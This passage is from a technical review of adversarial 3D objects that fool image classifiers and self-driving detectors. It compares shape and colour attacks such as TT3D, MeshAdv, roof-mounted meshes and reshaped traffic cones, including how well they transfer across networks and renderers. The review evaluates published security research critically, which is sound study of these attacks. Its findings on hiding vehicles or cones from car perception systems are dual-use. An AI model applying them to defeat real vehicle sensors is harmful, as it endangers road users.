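On other networks, the success rate of shape changes was only 3 to 11 percentage points below that of lighting changes. The gap was much larger in the viewpoint test with five training views, where lighting changes succeeded in 64.2 percent of views and shape changes in 3.6 percent. The success of the altered shapes therefore seems to depend heavily on the camera's viewpoint but much less on the network.

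The paper doesn't report how often these four networks mislabelled the unaltered objects, so the transfer rates are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose cameras and backgrounds that gave the right label before the attack, but apparently they checked this only on ResNet. AlexNet mislabels more than 40 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and DenseNet about a quarter, and the networks' transfer rates rank in roughly the same order as their error rates on those photographs.

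If AlexNet had already mislabelled 40 percent of the unaltered renders, the attack would have fooled it in only about half of the remaining pictures. If DenseNet had mislabelled 25 percent, the attack would have fooled it in about a fifth of the remainder. The real starting errors were probably lower, since pictures that ResNet gets right tend to be easier for other networks too. Random displacements would be another useful control, because they caused errors in 17.5 percent of pictures on ResNet-101 and might cause more on a weaker network.

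### Any wrong label or the chosen one

These transfer rates apparently count any wrong label as a success. Getting a second network to give one particular wrong label is much harder. ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 labels, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, but a targeted attack with only one.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a loaf of bread as a stove. Networks trained on the same photographs probably recognize bread by largely the same features, so a change that stops one network from recognizing the bread may also work on others. But the details that make one network classify the loaf as a stove may work only on that network.

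Huang and colleagues measured targeted transfer while developing TT3D. They chose 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories, gave each a random target label, and built the attacks on either ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121. They then rendered each altered object from 100 random viewpoints and counted how often eleven networks gave the target label.

A strengthened version of *MeshAdv*, used for comparison, could change vertex colours as well as positions, with no limit on the colours. When built on ResNet-101, it produced the target label on that network in 99.90 percent of renders. On the other ten networks, the rate ranged from 0.84 percent for VGG-19 to 8.73 percent for ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-101. The attacks built on DenseNet-121 succeeded 99.12 percent of the time on that network and 1.10 to 3.91 percent of the time on the others.

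Picking labels at random would hit the target 0.1 percent of the time, so the attack did transfer slightly. The strengthened attack altered the images more than TT3D did by the perceptual distance measure (0.19 against 0.12), so its changes weren't too faint to transfer. The objects also fooled their surrogate from nearly every direction, so viewpoint wasn't the problem. An attack can evidently work from many viewpoints and still depend on features specific to one network.

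The low rates don't contradict the 40 to 71 percent that Liu and colleagues found, because Huang and colleagues don't report how often the other networks gave a different wrong label, and that share could have been large. The comparison also doesn't measure how well changes to shape alone transfer, because this version of *MeshAdv* could also repaint the objects.

### Colours from a radiance field

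TT3D transfers much better because it changes colours indirectly. It starts by training a neural radiance field on a few pictures of an object from different sides. The field stores lists of numbers in two 3D grids, one for geometry and one for appearance, and two small neural networks turn those numbers into density and colour. A standard algorithm called marching cubes then extracts a mesh from the density. The colour of a vertex at position x is

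c = M(G(x))

where G looks up the appearance grid's numbers at x and M is the small network that converts them into a colour.

The strengthened *MeshAdv* adjusts each vertex colour c separately, while TT3D adjusts the numbers in the grid G and the weights in M. Changing one entry in G recolours the vertices around it, and changing one weight in M can recolour the whole object. This makes it harder for the optimizer to cover the surface in unrelated specks of colour that work only against the surrogate. In the paper's pictures, the strengthened *MeshAdv* covers objects in noise, while TT3D produces patterns that look more like part of the object.

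The attack minimizes the average cross-entropy of the target label over random viewpoints, plus the penalties on appearance and shape described earlier. Huang and colleagues also tried adjusting only the grid or only the small network. The table gives the results for attacks built on ResNet-101. The last column is calculated from the paper's individual rates.

| Attack | On ResNet-101 | Range on ten other networks | Average of the ten |
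|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened *MeshAdv* | 99.9% | 0.8% to 8.7% | 3.3% |
| TT3D, small network only | 56.9% | 22.9% to 56.2% | 33.0% |
| TT3D, grid only | 80.9% | 37.3% to 80.6% | 52.9% |
| TT3D, both | 89.0% | 51.5% to 89.1% | 65.4% |

The full method loses 11 points on the surrogate but gains 62 on the other networks. The attack transfers to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, reaching 69.8 percent on Swin-B and 55.8 percent on ViT-B/16, the two transformers among the ten networks. Success also depends on how much the object may change. Most of the networks predicted the target label in more than 80 percent of renders at the weakest penalty setting, and the lowest rate for any network at the strongest setting was above 30 percent.

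TT3D moves vertices directly, much as earlier attacks do, because Huang and colleagues found that adjusting the geometry inside the radiance field deforms objects badly. Keeping the result close to the original would also require running marching cubes repeatedly during the attack, which takes too long. The method therefore limits overfitting to the surrogate only for colour. A comparable scheme for shape, with a few shared parameters that each move many vertices, might transfer better than separate displacements, but they did not test one.

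### How much the shape adds

To test whether moving the vertices helps, Huang and colleagues compared the full attack with a version that changed only colours. The averages are again calculated from the individual rates.

| Surrogate | What the attacker changed | On the surrogate | Average of ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Colour | 91.6% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-101 | Colour and shape | 89.0% | 65.4% |
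| DenseNet-121 | Colour | 94.3% | 44.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Colour and shape | 96.7% | 51.1% |

Colour changes account for most of the transfer to other networks. Adding shape changes raised the average transfer rate by 4 points for one surrogate and 6 for the other. All twenty individual transfer rates went up, so the benefit is probably real, although the results aren't independent because they come from the same objects.

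In the ResNet-101 tests, a large part of the gain came from DenseNet-121, where the rate rose from 73.0 to 89.1 percent, slightly above the rate on the surrogate itself. The other nine networks gained 3 points on average. The gains were more even for attacks built on DenseNet-121, ranging from 0.9 points on ViT-B/16 to 11 points on VGG-16.

On ResNet-101 itself, moving the vertices lowered the success rate by 2.6 points. The option to move vertices can't make the best possible attack worse, since the attacker can leave them in place, but the optimizer doesn't necessarily find that attack. It has more variables to adjust and more penalties to satisfy in the same number of passes. With only 100 objects, a difference this small could also be chance.

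Huang and colleagues give no figures for shape alone, explaining that changing only the geometry while keeping the shape natural-looking "hardly achieves successful targeted attacks with arbitrary objectives". In *MeshAdv*, shape alone produced the chosen label almost every time, but that attack only had to work from one camera, chose among six target classes, and searched for a suitable penalty weight for each picture. TT3D has to work from random viewpoints, towards labels from anywhere in ImageNet, under one fixed set of penalties. With only the shape changed, its objects also keep their original colours, which still point to the right label.

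Both findings can be true if a small change of shape can make a network give a chosen label in one picture but not from all sides. Huang and colleagues wrote "hardly" without giving a number, and it could mean 1 percent or 10 percent, so it is unclear how strict that limit is. An untargeted test of the same shapes might have succeeded much more often.

#### Detectors and captions

The colour-and-shape objects also affected models built for other tasks. Huang and colleagues placed the objects on a white background and gave the pictures to Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. It detected the target label with a score above 0.5 in 76.9 percent of tests. BLIP, a captioning model, included the target label in 32.3 percent of its captions for 100 objects, each shown from three viewpoints.

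The caption result is more convincing because BLIP generated the word without being given it. A detector given the prompt "stove" and a picture of a single object may draw a box around that object even if it looks only slightly like a stove. Running the same prompts on the unaltered objects would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### The same network, another renderer

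*MeshAdv* provides the clearest evidence on whether adversarial shapes still fool a network under a different renderer. Xiao and colleagues built the adversarial meshes for their main test with Neural Mesh Renderer, then rendered them in Mitsuba with the same camera and lighting settings. They gave each new picture to the network that the mesh had fooled. The table shows how often the network gave any wrong label.

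| Original target class | DenseNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

The attacks almost always produced the chosen label in the original renderer, but rarely did in a different renderer. After a change of renderer or network, preventing the correct label is easier than producing a particular wrong one.

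The 60 percent figure also needs a control. Xiao and colleagues discarded every unaltered render that either network misclassified, but they made those renders with Neural Mesh Renderer. They don't say how many of the unaltered objects the networks would have mislabelled in Mitsuba. If a plain grey chair is hard to recognise under more realistic light, some of these errors have nothing to do with the attack.

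Neural Mesh Renderer ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces, and both depend on the small bumps and dents that an attack creates. One example is a long groove with perpendicular sides, lit evenly from every direction, in a surface that reflects half the light falling on it. Neural Mesh Renderer gives the sides the full ambient light. With realistic light, each side blocks some of the light that would reach the other, and reflected light replaces only part of the loss, so the sides receive about 17 percent less light on average. That is as large as the effect of the 10-degree tilt in the example at the start, so changing the renderer can alter the shading as much as the attack does.

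Painted patterns should be less affected by a change of renderer than shape changes are. If two neighbouring matte faces receive equal light and the paint on one is half as bright, that face looks half as bright as the other in either renderer. Shape changes create contrast by tilting faces of the same colour, and that contrast depends entirely on the light.

### When the camera and lighting are unknown

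Xiao and colleagues also designed a procedure for a scene whose camera and lighting settings are unknown, as they would be with a real camera. The attacker needs the original mesh S, one photorealistic picture I* of the scene, a mask M marking the object's pixels in that picture, and full access to the network.

1. Estimate the camera. The program draws the object's outline from different camera positions and looks for the position P that makes ‖R_mask(S; P) − M‖² smallest. R_mask draws only the silhouette, so the lighting doesn't matter yet.
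2. Estimate the lighting. With the camera fixed, the program adjusts five distant lamps and an ambient light to minimize ‖M ∘ (R(S; P, L) − I*)‖². The symbol ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel, which limits the comparison to the object.
3. Build the adversarial mesh in Neural Mesh Renderer with these estimates. The program adds small random changes to the camera and lighting as it goes, and continues until the attack succeeds with high confidence.
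4. Put the altered mesh back into the original scene, render it in Mitsuba with the true settings, and give the picture to the network.

The estimates can't be exact. Light varies across the photorealistic scene because objects block and reflect it, while the model in step 2 lights every part of the object with the same lamps. The camera estimate can also go wrong, since an aeroplane has nearly the same outline from straight ahead and from straight behind. Step 3 is meant to compensate for these errors by making the attack work for a small range of settings.

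Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on one scene for a classifier and one for a detector. In an outdoor scene under skylight, the classifier labeled an airliner as a "hammerhead", a kind of shark. In an indoor scene, a reshaped Stanford Bunny made the detector miss the leftmost chair, and the paper includes control images for comparison. The paper doesn't report how many scenes or target labels the researchers tried, so these examples show that targeted transfer is possible but not how often it works.

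Direct transfer to Mitsuba failed for most targets even with the exact camera and lighting, yet the procedure succeeded with rough estimates. Precise settings were therefore probably not the most important factor. The procedure more likely succeeded because of the random variation and the high confidence in step 3, or the two scenes may have been favourable. Running steps 3 and 4 on all 504 renders from the main test would have settled this.

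An attacker who can use the photorealistic renderer freely can also search without gradients, by rendering many candidates and keeping the ones that work. Xiao and colleagues note that Zeng and colleagues did this for their non-differentiable renderer. The search takes a lot of computation, because each candidate needs a slow photorealistic render and a mesh has tens of thousands of coordinates to search.

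### Blender and MeshLab

Huang and colleagues tested targeted transfer between renderers on a larger scale. They built the TT3D objects in nvdiffrast and rendered them again in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and MeshLab, a tool for viewing and editing meshes. The results on the surrogate network show the effect of changing only the renderer. The averages for the other ten networks, calculated from the individual rates, show the combined effect of changing both the network and the renderer.

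| Surrogate | Renderer | On the surrogate | Average of ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-101 | MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | nvdiffrast | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | Blender | 88.8% | 35.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | MeshLab | 74.7% | 39.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly. This understates the losses, which were 28 points for ResNet-101 in MeshLab and averaged 12 to 18 points for networks not used to build the attack. Still, the attack produced the chosen label in 35 to 49 percent of pictures when both the network and the renderer were different from those used to build it, far more than changes to shape alone have achieved in comparable tests.

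On the surrogates, the attacks lost less of their success in Blender than in MeshLab, even though Blender is the more capable renderer. How closely the new renderer's lighting and colours match the old one's probably matters more than how realistic its images are.

The paper doesn't repeat the colour-only comparison in Blender or MeshLab, so it can't show whether moving the vertices helped there. The colour changes probably accounted for most of the attack's effect, as they did in nvdiffrast. No published test seems to change both the network and the renderer for a shape-only mesh.

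### Joining the two kinds of renderer

Differentiable renderers usually lack weather, traffic and other features of a simulator. Researchers therefore often test their attacks in simulators that supply no gradients, as Hull and colleagues describe. Several newer tools are meant to provide both gradients and simulator features.

*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presents UNDREAM, which links the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to the current, differentiable version of Mitsuba. Unreal renders the scene, including its weather and moving objects, and the victim model processes the images. UNDREAM calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and passes it to Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object seen from the same camera. Mitsuba propagates the gradient back to the object, UNDREAM updates the object,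 and Unreal renders the scene again.

UNDREAM updates only the texture and keeps the vertices fixed, so it does not carry out shape attacks. In its tests on the detector DETR, with no effective limit on colours, classification accuracy fell from 100 to 9.5 percent. For detection, the text gives a mean average precision of 6.9 percent after the attack, but the lowest figure in the results table is 14.3 percent.

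Extending the method to vertices looks possible, since Mitsuba can calculate the necessary gradients, but it would be more sensitive to small misalignments between the two renderers. The gradient from Unreal's image is useful for changing a texture as long as each pixel shows roughly the same part of the surface in both programs. At the object's outline, however, an error of a single pixel could assign the gradient to the background instead of the object. The method would also have to load a new mesh into Unreal after every step.

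Two studies of attacks on robots combine renderers in a simpler way. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) draws the scene in an ordinary simulator and the object in a differentiable renderer, then pastes the two together:

I = (1 − M) ∘ I_sim + M ∘ I_diff

The mask M is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. *Tex3D* does much the same with nvdiffrast and the physics simulator MuJoCo, matching the camera and lighting so that the object fits into the scene. Both studies optimize only the texture, so M stays fixed for a given view. Moving vertices would change M along the object's outline, and the attack would also need a gradient for that change. Pasting the object in also makes it harder to include the shadow it casts on the scene.

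Phute and colleagues extended UNDREAM in 2026 with ALLUDE, which again changes only texture. It suppressed detection in 40 of the 86 settings that they could score. They also used ALLUDE to test car textures published by other groups against DETR, a detector those groups hadn't designed them to fool. With a fixed camera, the strongest texture, RAUCA, hid the car completely in all nine weather and lighting conditions. Over four other camera paths, DETR's average precision on the car rose to 0.46, compared with 0.96 without an attack.

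The same test shows why transfer results need controls. An unoptimized random texture reduced the car's average precision from 1.00 to 0.10 at dusk and to zero at night. Without this control, a weak attack tested at night would have looked perfect. The earlier transfer tests on reshaped objects lack a comparable control, such as random dents of the same depth.

ALLUDE's results also varied between objects. Texture attacks hid traffic lights in all eight settings, but pedestrians in only one of ten and fire hydrants in none of ten. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mostly from their outlines, which texture changes can't alter. They add, however, that the same texture budget has different effects on different objects. If outlines are the reason, hydrants would be a good test for a shape attack, since moving vertices can change the outline.

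## Altered objects inserted into recorded driving scenes

An attacker can insert the altered object into recordings made by a real car instead of building a scene in a simulator. The street, traffic and sensor noise are then real, and only the object is synthetic. Researchers have mainly used this method against the detectors of self-driving cars, many of which combine camera images with LiDAR. Moving a vertex changes what both sensors record, so a new shape can hide an object from such a detector without affecting image recognition.

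### Placing an object in a recording

An attacker can't rebuild the object for every street, so one shape has to work in many recordings. They again use expectation over transformation, but average the loss over these recordings instead of over randomly chosen cameras.

Tu and colleagues insert a mesh onto the roof of a recorded car in four steps.

1. Find the roof. The program fits a smooth car model to the LiDAR points on the car and treats the top 20 cm as the roof. The mesh goes in the centre and faces the same way as the car.
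2. Simulate the LiDAR. The program traces rays at the angles used by the original sensor, and each ray that hits the mesh adds a point to the scan.
3. Draw the image. The renderer uses the position and lens settings of the original camera, with one distant lamp as the sun.
4. Deal with occlusion. Where a new LiDAR point and a recorded one compete, the program keeps the nearer. A photograph contains no distances, so a separate network estimates them from the image and the LiDAR points, and the program draws the mesh only where nothing stands in front of it.

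The method leaves out shadows and reflective materials, so even a large object casts no shadow on the car beneath it. These omissions also affect unaltered objects, which is why a plain or random object is a useful control.

### A mesh on the roof

Tu and colleagues started from the 162-vertex sphere described earlier. It could grow within a box 1.6 metres across and 1 metre high, large enough to be very conspicuous as luggage. Each of its 320 faces had a 5 by 5 grid of adjustable colours.

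The attack targeted MMF, a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR and outputs boxes on a map of the road seen from above. The recordings came from KITTI, a public driving dataset with 12,284 vehicles, and XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicles that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities. The table gives the share of previously detected vehicles that MMF missed when the mesh was on their roofs.

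| Mesh on the roof | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colours | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Optimized through the LiDAR branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Optimized through the camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Optimized through both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

The attack works mainly through the camera. On XENITH, adding the LiDAR gradient raised the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

But these rows do not separate the effect of shape from that of colour. Both sensors recorded the same mesh in every test, and only the part of the detector that supplied the gradient changed. The LiDAR gradient can move vertices but can't change colours, because the simulated LiDAR points have none. The second row is therefore close to a shape-only attack, but it did not use the camera gradient. That gradient changes vertices and colours together, so the share of the 43 percent due to shape is unknown.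 Tu and colleagues call texture crucial for corrupting images, but they report no test with the colours fixed.

The criterion for a detection was also strict, since a box counted only if its IoU with the vehicle's true box was above 0.7. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size fails this test if it is 80 cm too far forward. Some of the vehicles that the attack "hid" may therefore have been detected, but with a box in slightly the wrong place.

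The camera also gave some protection against LiDAR attacks. Under Tu and colleagues' LiDAR attack, a detector that used only LiDAR missed 31.9 percent of the vehicles in KITTI, while the combined detector missed 8.0 percent. But adding the camera also made possible an attack through the images, which was about as strong as the LiDAR attack on the LiDAR-only detector.

A mesh optimized on KITTI hid 14.2 percent of vehicles in XENITH, and one optimized on XENITH hid 12.6 percent in KITTI. Both figures are more than twice the rate for random meshes but less than half the rate on the original data. Tu and colleagues suspect that differences in image resolution and hardware weakened the transfer.

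The mesh could also create phantom vehicles, because the loss rewarded these too. At least one appeared in 11.8 percent of the XENITH attacks, compared with 4.2 percent for random meshes. Some were far from the mesh. MMF attaches image features to LiDAR points, and two objects only a few pixels apart in the image may be tens of metres apart on the road, so a small matching error can attach the mesh's features to distant LiDAR points.

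### When the camera decides where to look

Some detectors use the camera and LiDAR one after the other. In *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attacked one called Frustum-PointNet. YOLOv3 first draws a box around each car it finds in the camera image. A second network then takes the LiDAR points in the cone of space behind each box and fits a 3D box to them. If YOLOv3 misses a car, the second network never processes it, so Abdelfattah and colleagues call the image detector the bottleneck.

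They also put a mesh on the vehicle's roof, starting from a sphere 80 cm across. They first optimized its shape against the LiDAR network, using the true image boxes in place of YOLOv3's. Then they froze the shape and optimized its colours against YOLOv3. They never used gradients from YOLOv3 to change the shape, so the damage to YOLOv3 is evidence about the effect of colour.

The altered shape, added only to the LiDAR scan, cut the average precision for clearly visible cars from 85.7 to 37.4 percent. The paper has no comparison with an ordinary object, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the shape itself. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) made that comparison a few months later in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*. The detector's average precision was 91.2 percent with nothing on the roof, 52.8 percent with a plain grey sphere and 37.4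 percent with the altered shape, so about 70 percent of the drop came from having any object there at all. They explain that the LiDAR network was trained on tightly cropped regions around cars and had rarely processed objects on top of them.

The later paper also attacked EPNet, which combines features from both sensors throughout the network. The table shows the share of cars detected before the attack that each detector missed after it, again with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

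| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Shape optimized | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Colours optimized | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both optimized | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The 5.9 percent for EPNet comes from a grey mesh whose shape was the only thing the attack could change, and it was hardly better than the result for the plain sphere. This is a weak test of how well shape can fool a camera, though, because the camera image probably contributed nothing to the choice of shape. The paper presents this as an attack on LiDAR and describes the image renderer as a way to train the colours.

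Optimizing both shape and colour hid 15 percentage points more cars from EPNet than optimizing colour alone. Part of that gain may come from size, because the colour attack used the original sphere, 80 cm across, whereas the combined attack could stretch the mesh to 120 cm and so had more surface to colour.

The high figures for Frustum-PointNet include many cars for which the model still output a box. Its second network is designed on the assumption that every region contains a car, so it always outputs a box. With a looser IoU threshold, the model detected most of the cars again.

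### Reshaped traffic cones

*AdvMTO*, by Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), includes the most informative test of shape in recorded scenes, although only as a baseline for their own method. They tried to hide a traffic cone from three detectors that map the car's surroundings from above. DeepInteraction and BEVFusion combine cameras with LiDAR, while BEVFormer uses only cameras and a memory of earlier frames.

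The recordings came from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras around the car. Cui and colleagues placed an unaltered cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in 150 test scenes, in the centre or 25 cm to either side, which gave 450 placements. They kept the 181 in which all three detectors found the cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. The attack succeeded if, with the altered cone in place, the highest confidence for any cone detected within 1 metre of the correct position fell below 0.3.

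The baseline adapts MSF-ADV, an earlier attack that optimized a mesh for a single scene. Cui and colleagues instead optimized one mesh for each detector over all the training scenes. The mesh kept its original colours, and each vertex could move by up to 0.20 metres along each axis. They counted only placements in which the detector found the unaltered mesh, which left 142 for DeepInteraction, 166 for BEVFusion and 179 for BEVFormer.

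Their own cones consist of thousands of small flat discs, each with a position, orientation, size, opacity and colour. The main attack changes the discs' colours. For the two detectors that use LiDAR, another version moves a patch of discs up to 10 cm along the surface normals. The table compares success rates.

| Detector | Mesh, shape only | Discs, shape only | Discs, colour only | Discs, both |
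|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 72.54% | 33.80% | 100% | 100% |
| BEVFusion | 3.01% | 60.24% | 22.89% | 80.72% |
| BEVFormer | 41.90% | Not tested | 85.47% | Not tested |

#### The camera-only result

The 41.90 percent success rate against BEVFormer is the clearest evidence that shape alone can hide an object from a camera in real street scenes. BEVFormer receives no LiDAR data and the colours stayed fixed, so the new shape could only have worked through the images. The attack succeeded in 75 of 179 placements, all in scenes that the optimizer had not used. Average confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.42, so the original detections were not borderline.

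The optimization may have been too short to find the best shape. The mesh went through 133 updates, each based on about eight recordings, whereas Xiao and colleagues ran 5,000 passes for a single image. Cui and colleagues also wrote this version of MSF-ADV themselves, and researchers have less reason to perfect a baseline than their own method. A longer or better-tuned run could well hide the cone more often.

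Other features of the test could make the result look stronger than it is. A movement of 0.20 metres along each axis allows a diagonal shift of 0.35 metres, which is large for an object that is usually 0.5 to 1 metre tall. Cui and colleagues note that the altered meshes are visibly distorted. If a cone is so distorted that it no longer counts as a cone, a detector that doesn't label it as one is hardly wrong, although a car should still avoid it. They did not test random dents of the same depth, so some of the 75 successes may be due to distortion in general.

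They did run such a control for colour, using random colours that changed the image about as much as the optimized ones. BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.79 for the unaltered cone, 0.82 with random colours and 0.10 with the optimized colours.

Changing the colour also hid the cone from BEVFormer about twice as often as altering the mesh did, even though each colour value could change by only 8 percent of its full range. The comparison isn't exact, because the recoloured cone was made of discs rather than a mesh, but the discs' geometry stayed the same, so the cone kept its shape.

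#### How shape reaches a detector with LiDAR

The 3.01 percent for BEVFusion, or 5 placements out of 166, more likely reflects a failed optimization than an ability to cope with changes of shape. The optimization barely lowered the average confidence, from 0.473 to 0.472. When Cui and colleagues instead tried twelve ready-made deformations on the disc cone and kept the best one, they hid the cone in 60 percent of placements, with movements no larger than 10 cm.

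Most of that effect came through LiDAR. When Cui and colleagues gave the detectors LiDAR points from the reshaped cone but the camera image of the original, BEVFusion's average confidence fell from 0.443 to 0.241. Putting the new shape in the camera image as well, with the cone's colours unchanged, made essentially no difference (0.243). DeepInteraction's confidence fell from 0.543 to 0.366 with the new shape in the LiDAR data alone, and to 0.338 with it in both.

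A shift of 10 cm is five times the simulated LiDAR measurement noise, so it moves the points on the cone clearly out of place, even though there are few of them. At 6.5 metres, the simulated scan lines are about 15 cm apart vertically, and Cui and colleagues keep at most 34 points on the cone per scan. In a camera image, a smooth bulge of the same size slightly alters the cone's outline and shading but leaves its orange and white bands in view.

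The mesh attack on DeepInteraction succeeded in 72.54 percent of placements, and the camera and LiDAR may have contributed differently to that result. DeepInteraction depends heavily on its cameras. When the disc cone was both recoloured and reshaped, its camera image alone was enough to hide it in all 181 placements, while its LiDAR points alone hid it in 51. Cui and colleagues did not repeat this sensor swap for the mesh attack, which could have worked through either sensor.

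In *3DGAA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also move small blobs instead of vertices, but they use images from the driving simulator CARLA, not recorded scenes. Their main result, a fall in average precision from 87.2 to 7.4 percent, comes from changing geometry and colour together. They report attacks on geometry alone only as curves, which rise quickly during the first 30 passes but end below the curves for colour. Even these curves don't isolate shape as a plain mesh would, because each blob has its own colour and sliding blobs across the surface also rearranges the pattern on it.

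#### Past frames

A detector that uses past frames can still find an altered object if it recognised the same object a moment earlier. Cui and colleagues tested BEVFormer with the recoloured cone in the current frame and either the original or the recoloured cone in the earlier frames. The attack succeeded in 71 percent of placements with the original cone in the earlier frames and in 86 percent with the recoloured one. The attack is therefore more likely to succeed when the altered object stays in place than when it appears suddenly.

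The way researchers insert the object into earlier LiDAR scans also affects how well a detector recognizes it before any attack. BEVFusion uses the current scan and nine earlier ones. When Cui and colleagues added the unaltered cone only to the current scan, its average detection confidence was 0.33, compared with 0.44 when they simulated it properly in all ten.

#### Heading and distance

Cui and colleagues optimized their own disc cones at 6.5 metres with headings of −30, 0 and 30 degrees, then tested them at other distances and headings. They did not do this for the mesh. The table gives the average confidence after optimization, so lower values are better for the attacker.

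| Position of the cone | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, facing the car | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 6.5 m, facing the car | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 8 m, facing the car | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 10 m, facing the car | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 6.5 m, turned by −45° | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 6.5 m, turned by 45° | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The cone used against BEVFormer differed from the original only in colour, and the attack weakened when the cone was moved or turned. Moving it from 6.5 to 10 metres away raised the detector's average confidence from 0.07 to 0.60, and turning it 15 degrees beyond the training range had nearly as large an effect. BEVFusion's confidence fell as the distance increased, but distant cones also receive fewer LiDAR points. Without scores for the unaltered cone at each distance, it is unclear how much of that decline the attack caused.

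A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake on a dry road after the driver or computer reacts. At that speed, an attack that works at 6.5 metres but fades by 10 would therefore come too late to keep the detector from spotting the object in time to brake. It would matter more in a car park or at walking pace.

The reshaped mesh might be even more sensitive to position, because altered shapes worked poorly from new directions in the tests by Liu and colleagues. All its reported successes come from cones 6.5 metres ahead and at most 25 cm off centre. The view of the cone in the current frame hardly changed from scene to scene, although the backgrounds did.

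The cones were inserted only digitally. For the camera images, the program did not check for objects in front of the cone, so it would draw the cone over a pedestrian standing nearer to the camera. This probably happened rarely at such a short distance. Cui and colleagues list tests with manufactured cones and real sensors as future work.

### An altered object beside a car

In *SABER*, Li and colleagues also used nuScenes and attacked camera-only detectors, but their mesh hides the vehicles next to it rather than itself. It starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres high and 60 cm across, placed 10 cm from a rear corner of a vehicle. The same mesh has to work beside many vehicles and in all six cameras.

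The paper's main results combine changes to shape and colour, but a supplementary test separates them for the detector BEVDet. The score is mean average precision over all object types, from 0 to 1.

| Scene | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No cylinders | 0.309 |
| Plain grey cylinders | 0.263 |
| Shape optimized | 0.252 |
| Colours optimized | 0.136 |
| Both optimized | 0.130 |

Changing the shape lowered the score by only 4 percent compared with plain cylinders, while changing the colours lowered it by 48 percent. Adding the plain cylinders lowered the score more than optimizing their shape did. During testing, Li and colleagues placed up to 15 cylinders in each scene, so the cylinders must have blocked the view of many objects.

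Vertices could move by up to 10 cm, a third of the cylinder's radius, so a tight limit on movement doesn't seem to explain the weak effect of shape. The attack also used 28,130 training frames over ten rounds. Li and colleagues note that their result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that geometry alone has little effect.

They also measured how much realistic occlusion weakens the attack. Their program checks whether a recorded object lies between the camera and the mesh, then uses the segmentation model SAM2 to cut that object's outline out of the rendered mesh. With an IoU threshold of 0.3, the combined attack hid 61 percent of vehicles from BEVDet when the mesh always appeared in front, but 45 percent with correct occlusion. For BEVFormer, the rate fell from 41 to 25 percent. The test that separated shape from colour apparently left this correction out, since its score for plain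 cylinders matches the uncorrected score. The mesh's shape therefore had little effect even when the mesh was in full view.

The contrast with the reshaped cone is large, but the two attacks involve very different tasks. The cone's own pixels provide most of the evidence that it is a cone, so changing its shape directly weakens that evidence, whereas a cylinder has to disturb the detection of a car whose appearance is unchanged. The cone also stood in nearly the same place ahead of the camera, while the cylinders appeared at many distances and angles, conditions in which shape attacks had already done badly in rendered tests. The cone's vertices could also move twice as far along each axis, and the detectors were different. Li and colleagues tested shape alone only on BEVDet, and Cui and colleagues tested it without LiDAR only on BEVFormer, so no result yet compares the two tasks on the same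 detector.

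## Printed objects in front of real sensors

Even when the street scene is a real recording, a program renders the altered object, so its surface and lighting match what the attack assumed. That match isn't guaranteed for a manufactured object, because a printer builds the surface, the surroundings light it, and a lens and sensor turn the light into pixels. Few researchers have put an altered shape in front of a camera, and those who did either changed its colours too or attacked LiDAR at the same time.

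### From the mesh to the photograph

Desktop printers that melt plastic usually build an object in layers 0.1 to 0.3 mm thick, so a gentle slope becomes a staircase. A camera directly above sees only the level tops of the steps. By the matte shading formula, a surface that leans 10 degrees towards a lamp at 45 degrees should look about 16 percent brighter than a level one if there is no ambient light, but an ideal staircase with the same average slope looks no brighter. Real layers have rounded edges, which would restore some of the difference, but the layers also leave fine parallel lines that are missing from the attacker's rendered images.

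Gloss causes a different kind of error, because the renderer that Liu and colleagues built assumes a matte surface and plastic often has a sheen. Tilting a shiny face by 5 degrees turns its reflection by 10 degrees, so small bumps can create or remove bright highlights. These highlights also move with the camera, unlike matte shading. Matte paint would help the attacker, but sanding off the gloss could also remove the shape changes that the attack relies on.

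The same renderer leaves out shadows and indirect light. A pale table reflects light onto the underside of a print, brightening surfaces that the renderer would draw dark, whereas a black table reflects too little to do this.

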